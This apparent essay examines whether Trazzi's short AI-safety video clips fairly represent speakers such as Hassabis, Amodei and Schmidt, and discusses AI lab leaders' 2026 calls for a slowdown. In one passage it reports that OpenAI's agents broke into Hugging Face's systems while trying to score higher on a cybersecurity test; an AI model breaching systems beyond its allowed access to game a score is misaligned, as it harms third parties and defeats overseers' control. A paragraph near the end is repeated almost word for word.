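Anthropic came closest to what Trazzi wanted. In a passage that Sloan quoted in July, the Anthropic Institute wrote that if developers could verify one another's behaviour, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others at or near the frontier did too. The marchers demand nearly the same thing, but Trazzi refuses to accept "expect" as a commitment. He is right that the difference matters, because Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause months before.

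Altman's own explanation for his change of tone was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pressure also came from inside the companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi described how 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace development, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

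The September statements followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow development, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). He warned that rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026). Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for Congress, though Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports him saying that pacing does not mean stopping.

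A security breach, a resignation and pressure from employees explain these statements better than marches of a few hundred people. In September the lab leaders clearly influenced Trazzi rather than the reverse, because he called that month's march in response to what Amodei and Altman had said. He can fairly take credit for putting a specific question to the labs before their leaders began calling for a slowdown, and for getting journalists to cover it. The clips' contribution is harder to establish. They included no call to march, and no organiser or reporter seems to have asked the marchers whether they had seen one.

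## Do the clips represent their speakers fairly?

No published critic seems to have accused Trazzi of distorting what a speaker said in a particular clip. His critics mostly complained about the project's cost, its lack of depth, or how little some clips had to do with safety. But a two-minute excerpt from a long interview can mislead viewers in several ways, and critics have raised most of them about Trazzi's clips or similar material.

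Cutting a clip can remove the speaker's caveats. Abramovitch came closest to accusing Trazzi of this when he complained about fidelity in the comments under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the forum version of his analysis with Chen, but he didn't say that Trazzi had changed anyone's meaning. Trazzi acknowledged that viewers might get "something short but potentially compressed" instead of a full explanation.

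A caption can also overstate what the speaker said. Nobody seems to have accused Trazzi of this, although one of his titles gives some grounds for doing so.

The choice of speakers can favour alarm and short timelines. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* made a related complaint about a July 2026 bootcamp in Berkeley, where nearly 60 creators had to post a short video every day. The reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that argued against taking extinction risk seriously, though an organiser said he would encourage such videos. Trazzi doesn't feature in the article.

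Finally, lab leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so anyone who repeats their predictions may be spreading their marketing. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who also wasn't discussing Trazzi, wrote in September 2025 that the idea of AI writing 90% of code had come mostly from people who sell AI tools (Willison 2025).

### Hassabis on a pause

In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis for 26 minutes at Davos. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and to let society adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. In Transformer's version of the question, every country would also join the pause.

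Hassabis began with "I think so" and went on for roughly another 200 words. The journalist Robert Wright quoted them in a newsletter article excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Hassabis said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. He imagined an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the world's best minds would take the final steps together with philosophers, social scientists and economists. His main qualification was that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

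A clip that ended at "I think so" would quote him correctly but give a poor idea of his position, because he spent much of the answer describing a joint project to finish building AGI carefully, which is quite different from stopping.

Stop the AI Race kept the qualification on its page for the March 2026 march, writing that Hassabis "would be open to it" but that international coordination was one of the key bottlenecks. This somewhat weakens his qualification, since he thought a pause would be useless without worldwide agreement.

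The larger problem is that "it" on the Stop The AI Race page seems to refer to the preceding sentence, which describes the campaign's request that Hassabis publicly commit to stopping if every other lab did. Chang had asked only whether he would advocate a pause. The page then says that "Demis has taken the first step", so a reader could easily conclude that he had partly made that commitment.

No reliable record outside X shows how Trazzi himself captioned the exchange, if he posted it there.

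Wright was less impressed than the safety advocates who applauded Hassabis online. He called the answer "actually a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis had also barely changed his mind. He had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought the whole world, including China, would need to stop. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and a lone programmer might have the computing power of a data centre at home by the time it ended.

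The same event page seems to represent Amodei less faithfully. According to the organisers, he told a Davos audience that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. In the remarks that SmarterX quoted, Amodei said that if American companies stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out. Transformer reported that he would prefer a slower pace but thought a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. He may have said "right now" at another point that week, but people who are demanding a precise commitment should be careful to distinguish a slower pace from a pause.

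### "Essentially all of the code"

The full title of the September 2025 clip about code was "AIS will be writing essentially all of the code in 12 months". Trazzi listed it on Manifund without naming the speaker, and it had 120,000 views.

The speaker was probably Amodei, who had used almost the same words at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all code. He also expected that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do.

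Trazzi's title changes "may be" to "will be" and leaves out the programmers. Amodei had sounded more confident about the 90% than about the last step, so the title presents his less certain prediction as firm. Viewers would still have heard "may" if the clip included his whole sentence. The caption on the screen may also differ from the title Trazzi gave donors.

The delay is a bigger problem than the verb. If this is the March interview, Trazzi posted the clip more than five months after Amodei spoke. Someone watching in early September would probably have counted 12 months from then and expected the change by September 2026, but Amodei meant March 2026. His nearer forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code, was also due that month. If the clip had been dated, viewers could have considered whether that forecast had come true when deciding how much to trust the rest.

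Fortune magazine made a similar mistake. In a photo caption, it reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time the following year. That leaves out both "may" and "essentially", whereas Trazzi kept "essentially".

Accounts of how the forecast turned out differ. Michigan Public (2025) reported in October that many software engineers were sceptical. One of them, Colton Voege, found AI great for small, single-use tools but hadn't seen any long-term improvement in his efficiency. Willison had started to hear the 90% figure from people he found much more credible than the sellers. Armin Ronacher, who created the popular web framework Flask, estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one infrastructure component at his new company. He warned that it was easy to end up with a system that only appeared to behave correctly.

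By February 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had not edited a line of code by hand since November. He told Fortune (2026) that he still checked what the tool wrote, and he predicted that many other companies and programmers would reach the same point by the end of the year. So as the 12 months ran out, Amodei's forecast had come true for at least one prominent engineer at his own company. It was too early for the industry as a whole, though much closer than Voege's experience would have suggested. Amodei was also right that programmers would still have work to do, which the title left out.

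Amodei has since made a bolder forecast that goes beyond writing code. Windows Central's *Engineers don't write code anymore* quoted him saying that "we might be 6-12 months away" from models doing everything software engineers do, and credited the quotation to an X account called Haider. News sites can therefore repeat wording supplied by people who post on X, so those people's captions and cuts matter even to readers who never see the original post.

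### Schmidt on the next two years

Trazzi's summary of the Schmidt clip mentioned automation, agents and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, but not where the footage came from.

The best match is a talk Schmidt gave in Washington on 10 April 2025, in which he described what he expected within one year and then within two. A 2024 talk at Stanford is also possible. According to Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he predicted there that agents, and models that could handle much longer texts, would arrive within a year. Trazzi prefers new interviews, so the source may be neither talk, and any comparison is tentative.

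In Washington, Schmidt said that AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human programmers within a year. He introduced the forecast with "We believe, as an industry", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. The attribution matters because Schmidt often reports what people in the industry think, which he has named the "San Francisco Consensus". Sadki (2025), in *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, put the consensus timeline at three years on average and Schmidt's own estimate at six. If a clip includes the forecast but not the attribution, viewers will think Schmidt's timeline is half as long as it is.

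Schmidt has used "recursive self-improvement" in more than one sense. In the April talk he said that computers were already generating 10 to 20% of the code in the leading labs' research programs, and called this recursive self-improvement. By December he was using the term for AI that learns on its own, and said "This is not true today", as The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported. He now expected AI to transform human life within four years. Someone who watched the clip in August could have formed a belief that Schmidt contradicted in December, even if Trazzi had cut nothing important. An editor can't prevent that, but he can give the date and explain what the speaker means by the term.

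The one-year period in Schmidt's prediction about programmers ended in April 2026. By then, AI was writing much more code, but people like Cherny were still supervising it.

### Whose forecasts does he repeat?

Trazzi could have made a very different set of clips from the same week of interviews. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) describes sharp disagreements among the field's best-known figures. Even Chang's interview with Hassabis could have supplied clips that gave the opposite impression. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Hassabis rejected Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and thought it would take "a lot longer". He argued that people can't hand over a task to AI that does only 95% of it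 well, because they need it to do the whole task reliably. He also thought talk of the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control, was very premature.

An editor could cut a reassuring clip about jobs from this interview and a worrying one about a pause, and both would be accurate.

None of the speakers Trazzi named to donors usually argues that powerful AI is far away or that the danger is small. Neither does Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns about the technology's dangers and whom Trazzi also planned to use. Yann LeCun, who thinks today's language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, isn't on the list. But Trazzi was raising money to spread AI safety content and never promised balance.

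A channel can have a point of view without being dishonest, but someone who comes across one clip in a feed doesn't know what the channel leaves out. This seems to be the strongest criticism of Trazzi, and editing the clips more carefully wouldn't address it.

Critics of AI safety videos sometimes accuse their makers of astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Transformer reported that the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "unaccountable dark money" when the Berkeley bootcamp opened for applications. Trazzi is less open to this charge because he published his budget and argued about his salary in public, although few of his TikTok viewers are likely to have read the discussion.

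The marketing charge applies to only some of his speakers. Amodei's company sells a coding tool, so a forecast that AI will write all code also gives customers a reason to buy one and investors a reason to expect a huge market. When Cherny offers evidence that the forecast is coming true, he is endorsing his own product. Harris and Yudkowsky don't sell AI, and Kokotajlo left a company that does.

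Commercial interest doesn't fully predict what people say, either. Hassabis has much the same incentive as Amodei but expects jobs to disappear more slowly. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks software is too complex for AI to automate completely, as Windows Central noted, even though Microsoft was already using AI to write 30% of its code.

People are now suspicious of AI lab leaders' warnings as well as their boasts. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". A company near the front might well gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind.

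This is awkward for Trazzi, who relies on viewers trusting a warning more when it comes from someone who sells the product. That is reasonable when the statement could harm the speaker's interests. Altman's remark about the privacy of ChatGPT logs could put customers off, but Amodei's prediction about code probably attracts them. Hassabis gave up nothing by supporting a pause that he thought the whole world would have to join.

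### Trazzi's defence

Trazzi's main defence is that the message in a clip "comes from the source, most of the time". He also points to the length of his clips. Of the ten most successful TikToks he analysed, four ran for less than a minute, two for one to two minutes, two for two to three, and two for three to four. He found that TikTok's algorithm doesn't pick up takes of 10 to 20 seconds, which gives him a practical reason to leave more of the argument in.

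This is a fair answer to the suspicion that he deals in soundbites, but viewers may still not hear the qualifications. Fewer than one in five were still watching the Schmidt clip at its halfway point. Speakers often make the striking claim first and qualify it afterwards, as Hassabis did, so even if an editor includes every word, most viewers will miss the qualification. Putting it in the caption, along with the speaker's name and the date, would help.

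Trazzi's other defence, which he gave when Chen asked about curating and creating, is that clips can amplify neglected material, even though profound influence needs original work. This is more convincing for the clip of Kokotajlo on fast takeoff than for the one of Amodei's forecast about code, because Fortune had covered that forecast months earlier. Many people on TikTok may not have seen it, though.

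This argument is more convincing for the clip of Kokotajlo on fast takeoff than for the clip of Amodei on code, because Fortune had covered Amodei's forecast months earlier. Many people on TikTok may not have seen that coverage, though.

Trazzi gave his TikToks 0.75 for how closely they matched his own views, and his longer YouTube work a full 1. The lower score is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that he doesn't edit every speaker to agree with him. But it measures his agreement with the clips, not their accuracy. The fidelity score that Abramovitch and Chen used doesn't measure accuracy either, because it rates how well a message comes across, and a misquotation can come across clearly.
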